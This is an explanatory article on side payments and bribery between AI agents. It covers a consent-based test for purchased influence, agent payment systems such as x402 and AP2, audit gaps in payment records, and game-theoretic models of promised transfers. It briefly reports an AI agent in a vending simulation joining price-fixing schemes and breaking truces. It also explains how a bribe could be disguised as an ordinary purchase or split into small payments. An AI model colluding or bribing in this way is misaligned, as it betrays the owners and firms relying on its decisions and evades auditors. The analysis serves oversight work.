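# Side payments between AI agents and the auditing of purchased influence

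## What a side payment between agents is, and when it buys influence

A side payment between AI agents is a transfer from one agent to another that the rules of their auction, vote or task do not require. An agent here is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for someone, including spending money. Its owner is the person or firm it acts for and whose money it spends. Some owners already give their agents budgets and let them trade. An agent that can pay a supplier can also pay a rival bidder, a voter or an inspector, so the same kind of transfer may buy either honest work or a corrupt decision.

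Research on side payments predates AI agents. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) cites game-theory work on them from 1991 onwards. It credits Faliszewski and colleagues (2006) with the first study of how computationally hard it is to bribe an election. They asked whether someone could make a preferred candidate win by changing the preferences of a limited number of voters. "Bribery" is a technical term in that literature, and one later paper treats it as recruiting members for a coalition, which is not obviously wrong. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) modelled owners who use learning algorithms to play repeated games such as auctions, and who let those algorithms pay one another at the owners' expense. Nobody in their model needs to be corrupt either, so detecting a payment is not enough to tell a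 bribe from a business deal.

### A tender run by agents

Suppose a firm wants a product manual translated into four languages, a $1,000 job. Its purchasing agent runs the tender. Three supplier agents (A, B and C), each acting for a different owner, submit bids. A panel of three other agents votes on the winner. An overseer (an agent assigned to monitor, score or punish other agents) checks that everyone follows the rules. The purchasing agent, the panel and the overseer all act for the firm.

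The rules require one payment, from the firm to the winner. Any other payment between the participants is a side payment. For example, A could pay B to translate two of the languages, pay B to stay out of the tender, pay a panel member for a vote, or pay the overseer to be lenient about a missed requirement.

If agent A promises a panel member $50 for a vote, that promise and its conditions are an offer, whether or not any money later moves. If the $50 arrives, it is a settled transfer. Baltaji and Varshney (2026) distinguish the two in *When Transparency Backfires*, where language-model agents can offer money to a leader who can fine them. The amount transferred from member *i* to the leader is $x_{i\ell} = a_i o_{i\ell}$, where $o_{i\ell}$ is the offer and $a_i$ is 1 if the leader accepts and 0 if not. The leader may also take the money and fine the payer anyway, so a settled transfer may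 buy no influence.

A's $50 is also a conditional payment: A owes it only if the recipient, or the whole group, acts in a stated way. "Fifty dollars if you vote for me" depends on one agent's vote, while "fifty dollars if I win" depends on the whole panel's. Kolumbus and colleagues write the general case as $p_{ij}(s)$, the amount agent *i* pays agent *j* when *s* is the list of all the agents' actions in that round.

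### A test for purchased influence

Purchased influence occurs when a payment changes a decision that someone trusted the recipient to make on other grounds. Someone must have entrusted the recipient with discretion, the payer must intend the payment to affect how the recipient uses that discretion, and the person who entrusted it must not have agreed to the payment.

These ideas all come from older thinking about people. Schmidtz, in *An Anatomy of Corruption*, describes corruption as a principal-agent problem, in which someone is given discretionary power for a particular responsibility and uses it for a personal agenda. The power need not come from public office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* gives the example of a bettor who bribes a boxer to throw a fight. The condition on aim matches what Drake (2021), in *Bribery and Business*, calls the element of intention.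 The payer must intend the wrong, not merely pay for an act that happens to be wrong.

The closest match in law is *Commercial bribing in the second degree*, a section of New York's penal code. A person commits the offence by conferring, offering or agreeing to confer "any benefit" on an employee, agent or fiduciary without the consent of the employer or principal, and with intent to influence the recipient's conduct in the employer's or principal's affairs. "Agent" here has its old legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and the section does not mention software.

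The test asks about consent, whereas most philosophers ask about wrongdoing and disagree about what kind is required. In Drake's classification, some accept any improper act, some require that the bribed person betray a principal, and others require a breach of the duties of an office or role. Asking about consent avoids most of that disagreement, and it suits a reviewer, who can look up what the firm authorised but not what is wrong. However, the test is weaker when instructions are broad, because an owner who told an agent to "get the best deal you can" has arguably agreed to a wide range of conduct.

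The test applies to offers as well as completed transfers. Drake notes that merely offering seems sufficient for bribery, and the New York section also covers offers. Whether the payer got anything for the money is a separate question, which depends on what the recipient would have decided without it.

Suppose A pays B $300 to translate two languages. B has discretion, since its owner lets it choose which jobs to take, and the payment steers that choice. But the owner agreed to this by sending B out to find paid work, so the payment is subcontracting. If the tender forbids subcontracting, A has broken a rule, but that is a different fault from buying influence. If $300 is three times the going rate and B drops its own bid the same afternoon, the excess starts to look like pay for dropping out.

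Paying B to stay out is hard to judge because both B's owner and the firm running the tender may be relying on B. The owner trusted B to decide whether to bid, but has no complaint if happy to collect $100 for doing nothing. The model that Kolumbus and colleagues use assumes this consent, since the owners choose what their agents will pay. The loser in their auctions is the auctioneer, whose consent nobody sought. The firm is in the same position in the tender. If the rules make every bidder undertake to bid independently, the firm relies on B to decide by looking at the job. A's $100 is aimed at that decision and the firm has not agreed to it, so the payment meets the test. Without such an undertaking, the payment does not meet the test, but the firm has still lost a competing bidder and can complain about reduced competition rather than betrayed trust.

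The payment to the panel member clearly buys influence. The firm gave each member a vote to cast on the price and quality of the bids, and A pays the member to cast it on some other ground without the firm's knowledge. This is true even if A would have won anyway, because A bought the member's vote, not the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses tenders to show how bribery spreads. Once competing companies routinely pay bribes, a company that refuses gets no serious consideration, so even companies that dislike bribery pay. C would be in that position if A and B both paid. The entry also holds that, although most corruption is habitual, a single bribe is corruption because it corrupts that particular tender.

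Paying the overseer for leniency meets all three conditions in the same way. But suppose A paid the overseer $20 to check A's bid today instead of Thursday. That is a grease payment, which speeds up something the recipient ought to do anyway. Drake distinguishes it from bribery because the payer is not seeking any wrongdoing. Under the consent test, though, the $20 still buys influence over the queue if the overseer decides its order and the firm has not agreed to sell places in it.

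### A gift, and a payment that is not money

Suppose A sends a panel member $50 with a thank-you note and no request. The member has been entrusted with discretion, and the firm has not agreed to the payment, but A's aim is still unclear.

New York law treats the giver and the receiver differently here. The giver needs only to intend to influence the receiver, but the receiver must take the benefit "upon an agreement or understanding" that it will influence their conduct (*N.Y. Penal Law Section 180.05*, reproduced by Public.Law). So if the case involved people, sending the $50 could be a crime even if accepting it was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition is closer to the rule for receivers, because it counts a payment as a bribe only if both sides understand that something is expected in return. In its example, one free hamburger does not usually corrupt a police officer,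 but a series of them given to several officers might, if the restaurant owner intended to get something like exclusive police protection and did get it.

Since the note doesn't establish A's aim, we have to infer it from the pattern of gifts, including whether A thanks anyone who has no vote and whether the gifts come only in the week of a decision. If A gives $50 only to panel members, shortly before they vote, the condition on aim is met regardless of the note's wording. A single gift with no pattern around it isn't enough to tell. The evidence may be better for software than for people, since A's instructions from its owner exist in writing.

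A could also send the panel member computing time, or a file of past bids from other translation tenders. The answer would be the same as for the $50, because the test deliberately does not mention money. Drake, following the philosopher John Danley, observes that more or less anything of value can serve as a bribe, such as free consulting for a politician in exchange for altered votes. The bookkeeping is different for data, though. In Baltaji and Varshney's game, a completed payment is a loss to the sender and an equal gain to the recipient, so it cancels out of the group's total. But A still has the file after sending it, and no balance has fallen.

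Data may also be something the panel needs. A sample translation that the rules require from every bidder is not a side payment. But if only A sends a useful file, and the firm never requested it, the file is a gift and the questions about pattern apply to it.

### Other ways to change an agent's decision

In collusion by talk alone, agents make an agreement without a transfer to back it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes an example from a simulation by Andon Labs, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-coordination schemes with rival vending-machine agents and then broke 11 truces. Persuasion gives the recipient nothing of value except reasons. A threat penalizes refusal, whereas a bribe rewards agreement.

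In practice, methods of influence are hard to separate. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests persuasion, deception and coercion between language-model agents as separate abilities, but not bribery. Its agents sometimes ignored the instruction to use only one method, so the researchers used other models as graders to catch violations, such as false claims from an agent told only to persuade.

### Why money can move an agent

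It may be possible to bribe software even though it wants nothing, but AI has been promoted as a defence against bribery. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) described it as "impervious to bribes". The BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM* reported the promise of tenders "100% free of corruption", and noted that the appointment was symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. The plan has since become more modest. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published in 2026 by the government's Media and Information Agency, described a procurement system in which technology supports every step and people still make the decisions.

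People around such a system can still take money. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among those tenders, and as of August 2026 no one had been indicted.

A side payment can influence an AI agent that has no personal need for money, as long as money counts towards whatever the agent is pursuing.

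Sometimes the owner arranges this directly, by telling the agent to maximise a balance. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under instructions to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The benchmark that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes scores an agent on one number, its money at the end of a simulated year. To an agent with that goal, $50 from a stranger is simply progress. Baltaji and Varshney gave some of their leaders a prompt that mentions only the leader's personal payoff, and accepted payments go straight into that payoff. The learning algorithms in Kolumbus and colleagues' model have no choice in the matter. Each one maximises

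$$v_i = u_i(s) + \sum_{j \neq i} \big(p_{ji}(s) - p_{ij}(s)\big),$$

which is its reward from the game, $u_i(s)$, plus what other agents pay it, minus what it pays them. A dollar from a rival weighs exactly as much as a dollar of profit.

The owner may also keep the proceeds. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total on behalf of people, who then met and exchanged the actual goods. The people gained from these deals, though the agents did not, and people who stand to gain have a reason to let their agents take money. B's owner would keep the $100 for staying out. A panel member's account belongs to the firm, so the firm receives A's $50 bribe even though it is the bribe's victim. If the panel then picks a bid that costs $150 more, the firm loses $100 overall.

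Money may also help an agent with the task itself. A panel agent that pays for each document check out of a fixed budget can check more bids with another $50, and it might correctly reason that accepting the payment would let it do a more thorough job.

Mentioning a reward does not always influence a language model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguished incentives that change a task's reward structure from wording that only restates a goal the agent already has, such as a line telling it how its performance will be measured. The wording made almost no difference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) mainly found the failure its title describes, but models did produce better work when told outright that the competition mattered and that they had to perform well. Quality rose in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and judges preferred the resulting text 76.8%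 of the time. Neither result is about taking bribes, but both suggest that an incentive must connect to something in the agent's task or instructions to have an effect. A's $50 does so for a panel agent instructed to grow its balance. It is much less likely to influence an agent that has no account and whose instructions mention only the quality of the bids, though only experiments can show whether a given model would turn it down.

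## How agents hold money and pay each other

An agent holds money through a wallet, software that keeps a secret cryptographic key and uses it to approve payments from an address on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The address works like an account number, except that no bank has checked whose it is. The balance is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency. The dominant one is USDC, which the company Circle issues and pegs to the dollar. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that USDC made up 99.6% of the value moved through x402, the most widely used payment system for agents.

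*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) compares the usual arrangement to an allowance. A developer loads an agent's wallet with USDC, and the agent pays for services as it works, without a person approving each purchase. In the tender, A's owner might load $500 so that A can hire help.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402 in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code like "404 Not Found". The web's engineers reserved the code for paid content in 1997. According to Visa, however, fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and the web came to rely on advertising.

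### One payment under x402

Suppose B sells translations at a web address, and A wants two of the tender's four languages for $300. A sends B's server an ordinary web request. The server replies with code 402 and a price quote, which gives the amount, the token and blockchain B accepts, and the address to pay. A quote can list several ways of paying. According to the developer reference from Fireblocks, a wallet provider, each entry fully describes one of them.

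A's wallet then signs an authorisation to move $300 from A's address to B's. The signed message also contains a time window and a nonce, a one-off number that stops anyone from using the authorisation twice. A repeats its request with the authorisation attached, but no money has moved yet.

B's server normally passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a third-party service that deals with the blockchain. According to documentation from Cloudflare, a network company that supports x402, the facilitator verifies the payment before the server fulfils the request. The facilitator also submits the payment to the blockchain, but never holds the funds.

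*Exact Scheme*, the part of the x402 specification that covers fixed-price payments, lists seven checks for the first operation. The signature must be valid, A must have enough money, and the authorised amount must cover the price. The time window must be open and the nonce unused. The token and blockchain must be the agreed ones, and a trial run of the transfer must succeed. These checks test whether the payment can go through, but don't cover its purpose.

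At settlement, the program that keeps USDC balances moves the $300 and publishes a notice that the authorisation has been used. The facilitator pays the blockchain's processing fee, known as gas. B's server returns the translations, but the ledger doesn't record the delivery. *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that x402 neither sets an agent's spending authority nor confirms that the seller delivered. Developers have to add spending limits separately.

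The public record of a payment shows only an amount, a time and some addresses, and the addresses are easy to misread. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. They explain that the facilitator's address appears as the transaction's sender, so a reviewer has to look for the address that signed the authorisation to find the payer. One operator may also control many payer wallets. The ledger doesn't label transfers as x402 payments, because the request and quote are exchanged off the blockchain, so the researchers had to identify them by matching transfers against a list of 30 known facilitators.

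A could use x402 to pay a panel member $50 for a vote. The member would need something to sell, such as a "document check" priced at $50, and A would buy one. On the ledger, this would look exactly like a $50 payment for a real check. A could also send the money without x402, since any wallet can send USDC to any address without a request or a quote.

Making the offer is harder, because under x402 the recipient names a price and the payer can only accept or refuse it. A has to propose a payment for a vote somewhere else, such as in messages between the agents. A also cannot write "fifty dollars if you vote for me" into the authorisation. The fixed-price scheme, which *x402 Specification v2* supports, makes payment depend on the amount, the time window and the nonce, not on anything the recipient does afterwards. Either A pays first or the member votes first, and whoever goes first has to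 trust the other to keep the agreement. They could avoid that problem by using a separate blockchain program to hold the money until the result is known, but then the condition itself might be on record.

### Cards, mandates and a registry

Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 for frequent, very small payments between agents. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), the service can support credentials, controls and guaranteed settlement across cards, stablecoins and other kinds of payment. In Mastercard's example, a merchant's agent sets up an online shop by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages.

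An ordinary card payment leaves private records with the network and the banks, including the amount, time, merchant and card account. A bank also knows which customer opened the account. An investigator with legal access to those records would have a much better chance of finding A's owner than one with only a blockchain address. It is less clear how much of this will hold for machine payments, especially those that settle in stablecoins. It is also unsettled how disputes will be handled. Visa notes that the rules for reversing card payments assume human speed and usually one clear order, whereas agents may transact thousands of times an hour through chains of other agents.

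Hodge describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. The evidence is a mandate, a record of how much the agent may spend, on what and for whom. In the version that Google published in 2025, the user approves a particular basket of goods or, if the agent will shop alone, signs an instruction with limits. The money itself travels by card or some other system. Google has added x402 as one option, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), so a single purchase can leave both a mandate and a ledger entry.

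If A's mandate covers "translation into two languages, up to $300", a reviewer can see that the payment to B fits and that $50 to a panel member doesn't. A mandate for "services needed for the tender, up to $500" would help much less. However well it is drafted, a valid mandate could still authorise a bribe, because it records the consent of A's owner, while whether the $50 buys influence depends on the consent of the firm, which gave the panel member its vote.

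ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The registries hold an identity entry for each registered agent, feedback about the agent, and the results of checks on its work. The standard doesn't move money, but it can link a wallet address to a named agent and a claimed owner, which x402 alone does not do. However, Hodge reports that the ownership claims are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them. An agent with an accurate entry could also still pay a bribe from a second, unregistered wallet.

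| | x402 on Base | Card network | AP2 mandate | ERC-8004 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and time | Public | Private, with the network and banks | Approved price or limit; the payment itself is elsewhere | None |
| Payer and recipient | Two addresses | Card account and merchant | The user who gave permission, and the merchant once chosen | One agent's identity, with no payment attached |
| Owner behind the payer | Missing | Bank's customer records | The user who signed | A claim that nobody has verified |
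| Owner's permission | Missing; a wallet signature shows only control of the key | Approval of the charge, perhaps with agent controls | Yes | Missing |
| Purpose | Missing from the ledger; the seller's quote may describe the item | Type of merchant, sometimes the item | The purchase as described to the user | Missing |
| Refused offers | Missing | Missing, apart from declined charges | Missing | Missing |
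| Recipient's later decisions | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing, unless someone posts feedback |

Payment records omit refused offers and later decisions because both happen outside the payment. If a panel member turns down A's $50, no money moves, so no payment system has anything to store. If the member accepts, the vote is recorded in the tender's files, and nothing in the transfer refers to it. A reviewer would need messages and votes as well as payments.

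Even the amount and time of a payment may cover several purchases. The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, lets an agent open a session by locking up money on the blockchain. The parties then meter usage off the blockchain before they settle, according to documentation from the data company Dune. The ledger therefore shows the session's payments but not each item. Hodge notes that some x402 sellers also let buyers settle a batch of purchases with one payment.

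### How much money moves

According to Grigera Naón, the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. The count comes from Chainalysis's *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) puts the total at about 138.5 million. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

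*Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* (Roy) cites Chainalysis data in which the few payments above $1 made up 95% of the value. A $50 bribe would therefore be unusually large for this system, though A could split it into 500 payments of 10 cents.

The total is small for a payment system. FintecDaily reports more than 165 million payments, including those on other blockchains, worth over $50 million, or about 30 cents each. Chainalysis lists inference (paying for an AI model to process a request) as the largest category of purchases, followed by data and search services. Agents also paid for security audits of code, and wallets from China accounted for about 90% of the volume in that category.

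These figures count payments through a protocol that does not require an agent at either end. Hodge explains that anyone can write a simple script that follows the same steps and leaves an identical record. Scheduled jobs and load tests also look the same.

Operators can also inflate the payment count at almost no cost by sending money back and forth between their own wallets, because the facilitator usually pays the gas. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing every x402 payment they found on Base would take about $356,000 in gas, which facilitators would pay. Operators have a reason to inflate the count, because public rankings order services by their number of completed payments. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee per payment on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by roughly 684,000. Some large operators were winding down their activity at about the same time, and the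 researchers do not separate the two causes.

Researchers examined 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026, to estimate how much of the traffic was real. They traced who had funded the wallets and where the money went afterwards. They call 21% of the payments fictitious because the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or the money never left a closed group. Another 64% stayed inside a group of linked wallets, most often wallets with a common funder. The remaining 15% reached an address outside any group they could identify.

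Three wallets made about 27 million of the fictitious payments in November 2025, almost entirely to themselves. All three then stopped within two seconds of each other. In one of the linked groups, an operator funded 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to the operator's collecting address. About 98% of the money sent there went back to the original funder.

Payments within a linked group are not necessarily fake. A company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one treasury, and some of the payments could be for real work that the ledger doesn't show. This is a serious obstacle for a reviewer, because tracing A's money to its source might lead only to the wallet company. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for independent trade, from the $188,000 that demonstrably reached a service advertised in Coinbase's catalogue to the $20.3 million that was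 not provably fictitious. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipient addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Other researchers also discard a lot of traffic, though their periods, blockchains and filters differ. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon, then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, about half. Visa and the data firm Artemis removed test traffic and wash trading (sham trades that inflate volume) from data up to April 2026, which left $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments. That is surprisingly many payments given how few Ling and colleagues could place outside a linked group, so the Visa filter probably misses much of the internal traffic.

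*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), whose payment figures run to September 2026, counts only the payments made through one x402 settlement program on Base. It finds 432,913 payments worth $130,171, and most of that money moved in circles on one day.

Chainalysis has some evidence that wallets are in regular use. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the wait was 18 minutes, and about 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits to suggest that developers are funding ongoing tasks. They may be, but an operator that sets up a batch of wallets and activates them all at once could produce similar numbers.

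### Who is paying whom

Hodge used two tests to try to estimate how much of the remaining $25.6 million came from agents. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an ERC-8004 registration or payments to more than one seller. The estimates ranged from 0.6% to 7.5% of the value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025.

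The tests assume that a real agent shops around. Hodge acknowledges that they would classify an agent as a script if it had one job and paid one service the same price every time. They would also miss A if its wallet's payments were mostly $50 and $300, because the average payment has to be under a dollar. The range is a reasonable guess for small purchases but of little use for larger deals between agents.

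Ling and colleagues also found that payers of advertised services were mostly active in particular hours, while the linked groups paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. People may have been directing many of the purchases that look most like real trade, whether or not they used agents to make them.

None of these studies separates payments to other agents from payments to ordinary sellers. Hodge's tests apply only to the payer. But every agent-to-agent payment has an agent as the payer, so if the looser test is about right, such payments make up at most $1.9 million of the money Hodge examined.

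Payments on Base also look more like customers paying shops than agents trading with one another. Ling and colleagues describe stars in which many wallets pay one central address. Money rarely flowed back, and at least half of the pairs among the 40 largest recipients had no payers in common. If agents regularly both bought and sold, the network would be more interconnected. However, an agent that sells to many customers would also be at the centre of a star, so the pattern can't show whether software or a person makes the decisions there.

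What should count as paying an agent is also debatable. If agent A pays two cents for a language model to check a sentence, it is buying an AI product from a company at a listed price. If A pays agent B to translate two languages or to stay out of the tender, B decides on its owner's behalf whether to accept. Only the second kind of payment can buy another agent's decision, and nobody has measured how common it is.

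## How a promised payment changes another agent's best choice

An offer of payment can change what another agent does even if the payment is never made. Game theorists explain this with payoff tables, which list each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Suppose A has won the tender and hired B for two of the languages, and both are on course to lose $100 on the job. Each has a glossary that would cost it $100 to prepare for the other and would save the other $200. They decide at the same time whether to share. Amounts are in hundreds of dollars, with A's payoff first.

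| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A keeps** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A is $100 better off keeping its glossary. Keeping is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a best reply to anything the others might do. It is strictly dominant because it is always better than sharing. B is in the same position. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own action. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to keep their glossaries, although both would do better if both shared.

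The numbers come from a prisoner's dilemma that Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) use in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*. They let each player make a binding promise to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates, which here means sharing. The promises change the table:

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **A keeps** | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

In the top right cell, A has shared and B has not, so B pays A 1. If both share, the two payments cancel. A promised payment of exactly 1 only offsets what an agent loses by sharing, so each agent is indifferent between its two actions. Mutual sharing is now an equilibrium, but so is every other cell, including the one where both keep.

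A slightly larger promise removes the tie. Suppose each agent promises the other 1.1 for sharing. If B shares, A gets 0 by sharing and −0.1 by keeping. If B keeps, A gets −0.9 by sharing and −1 by keeping. Sharing is now strictly dominant for both agents. Each is also willing to pay 1.1, because the other's glossary is worth 2 to it.

The idea that people can bargain their way out of such traps goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. The goal is an efficient outcome, meaning the one with the highest total payoff for the players. That total excludes everyone else, such as the firm running the tender if A and B paid each other to keep their prices high.

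### When players choose their own promises

The glossary example gave both agents the right promises. Jackson and Wilkie asked which promises players would choose for themselves in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (working paper 2000, journal article 2005). In their model, all players announce binding promises at the same time and see everyone else's before they play the game. A promise can depend on any combination of actions, including the promiser's own. The learning bidders studied by Kolumbus and colleagues pay one another under rules of the same form.

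In one example, two players can each contribute to a shared good. A contribution costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth another 3 to each.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contributing becomes an equilibrium, as with the glossaries. But player 1 could instead promise to pay player 2 1.1 for every contribution that *either* of them makes, while player 2 keeps its original promise. Player 1 would then have to pay player 2 even for its own contribution. If player 2 contributes, player 1 gets 1.8 by contributing and 2.9 by not contributing, so it doesn't contribute. Player 2 still contributes, because that leaves it with 0.1 instead of 0. Player 1's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9,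 and the total falls from 4 to 3. Since either player could do this, the matching promises are not an equilibrium in the larger game, where players also choose what to promise.

Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the result. Jackson and Wilkie give another prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperation can survive there because a player who buys the other's cooperation for 1 and then defects ends up with 4 − 1 = 3, no more than it would get by cooperating. The glossary game is similar, since A would end up with 1 − 1 = 0 if it bought B's glossary for 1 and kept its own. With the shared good, however, a player who buys the other's contribution and withholds its own ends up with nearly 3, more than the 2 it would get by contributing.

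Jackson and Wilkie turn this comparison into a general test. A player's solo payoff, $u_i^s$, is the most it could secure if it alone were able to make promises, assuming that the worst resulting equilibrium for it follows. In a two-player game, an existing equilibrium $x$ survives the introduction of promises if and only if

$$v_i(x) \ge u_i^s \quad \text{for both players,}$$

where $v_i(x)$ is what player $i$ gets at $x$ without any transfers. A player who is getting less than its solo payoff can announce a promise that cancels out the other's and adds the one it would have made alone.

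Even an efficient equilibrium can fail this test. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 1 + 2 = 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. This outcome is already an equilibrium, so the players don't need a side payment to reach it. But player 1 prefers the other equilibrium, in which it goes straight and gets 2. So it promises player 2 a payment of 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight.

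| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −19, 22 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The promise makes going straight dominant for player 1, which now gets 2 rather than 0 if player 2 swerves, and −10 rather than −19 if player 2 goes straight. Player 2 can see this, so it swerves. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0, which lowers the total from 3 to 2. Player 1 never pays the 20. Any promise above 11 would have had the same effect, because swerving when player 2 goes straight would still be worse for player 1 than crashing.

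The promise works as a threat because it changes player 1's own incentives, even though it looks like a generous offer to player 2. It also depends on player 2 not making a similar promise. If both players announced such promises simultaneously, going straight would be dominant for both and they would crash.

*Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018) studies a narrower kind of offer, which depends only on what the recipient does. Such an offer never changes how the payer ranks its own actions, because the payer owes the same amount whichever action it takes. Player 1 could not use the trick in Chicken with such an offer. To make swerving dominant for player 2, it would have to promise more than 2 and actually pay, which would use up its whole gain. A condition that mentions the payer's own conduct therefore deserves a closer look from anyone reviewing offers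 between agents.

However, the restriction prevents some useful deals. In an example from Goranko and Turrini, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player would have to promise more than 3 to make the other cooperate and would be left with less than 2, so neither wants to offer first. Goranko and Turrini solve this with an offer that takes effect only if the other player makes a stated offer in return. Each can then promise 3 without the risk of being the only one to pay. As with the glossaries, a promise slightly above the minimum makes cooperation strictly dominant.

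The result changes with three or more players, where Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of the original game can survive. Suppose A wants to commit itself not to take some action, and promises B and C a large sum $M$ each if it takes that action. A single rival could cancel this commitment by promising to pay $M$ back, but with two rivals, either one would have to pay A $2M$ after receiving only $M$. This makes commitments hard to undo, including those that hold a good outcome in place. Two players can get the same benefit by leaving deposits with an outsider who has no stake in the game, much like the blockchain program that could hold A's money until a result is known. But Jackson and Wilkie warn that the advantage depends on players acting separately. If B and C coordinated against A, the game would again be close to the two-player case.

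It is less clear how much the timing of offers matters. Jackson and Wilkie argue that making offers in turn would make little difference as long as each player can respond to the other's promises, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that offers made in turn produce more efficiency "of a certain type" than simultaneous ones.

### Small promises over several rounds

The promise in Chicken works because it is large enough to destroy an equilibrium in one move. Geffner and colleagues therefore cap promises and spread them over several rounds. Their protocol has four steps:

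1. Each player promises payments for whichever outcomes it likes, to other players or to nobody (it can commit to burn money). The total it promises for any one outcome in a round cannot exceed a small cap, $\delta$.
2. Everyone sees the promises, which are binding, and the payoff table changes accordingly.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. They return to the first step only if all of them agree.
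4. Once anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

A worked example shows what the cap does.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without promises, the only equilibrium is for both players to play A and get nothing. Both playing B would be worth 7 in total, but player 2 would lose 3 and so needs compensation. With a single round of unlimited promises, player 1 has no reason to cover the whole loss. It needs to promise only 1, which raises player 2's payoff from −3 to −2. That is enough to make both playing B an equilibrium, but it would leave player 2 worse off than if both played A.

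Under the protocol with a cap of 1, player 1 promises 1 on the outcome where both play B in each of six consecutive rounds. The payoffs for that outcome go from (10, −3) to (9, −2) after the first round and reach (4, 3) after the sixth, when the players stop and both play B. If player 1 skips a round or tries something else, player 2 votes to stop and both play A, so player 1 gets 0 instead of 4. Player 1 cannot escape this punishment with another promise, because a player who moves away from A alone loses 2, and one round can change the payoffs by only 1.

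Geffner and colleagues prove that this works widely. Take any finite game with a Nash equilibrium $\sigma$ that is non-degenerate, which roughly means that small changes in the payoffs leave a similar equilibrium in place. Let $w_{\max}$ be the highest total payoff available, and choose any division of it such that

$$\sum_i x_i = w_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad x_i > u_i(\sigma) \ \text{for every player } i.$$

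Then for some cap the whole process, including the promises and the votes, has an equilibrium in which each player gets exactly $x_i$. Smaller caps require more rounds.

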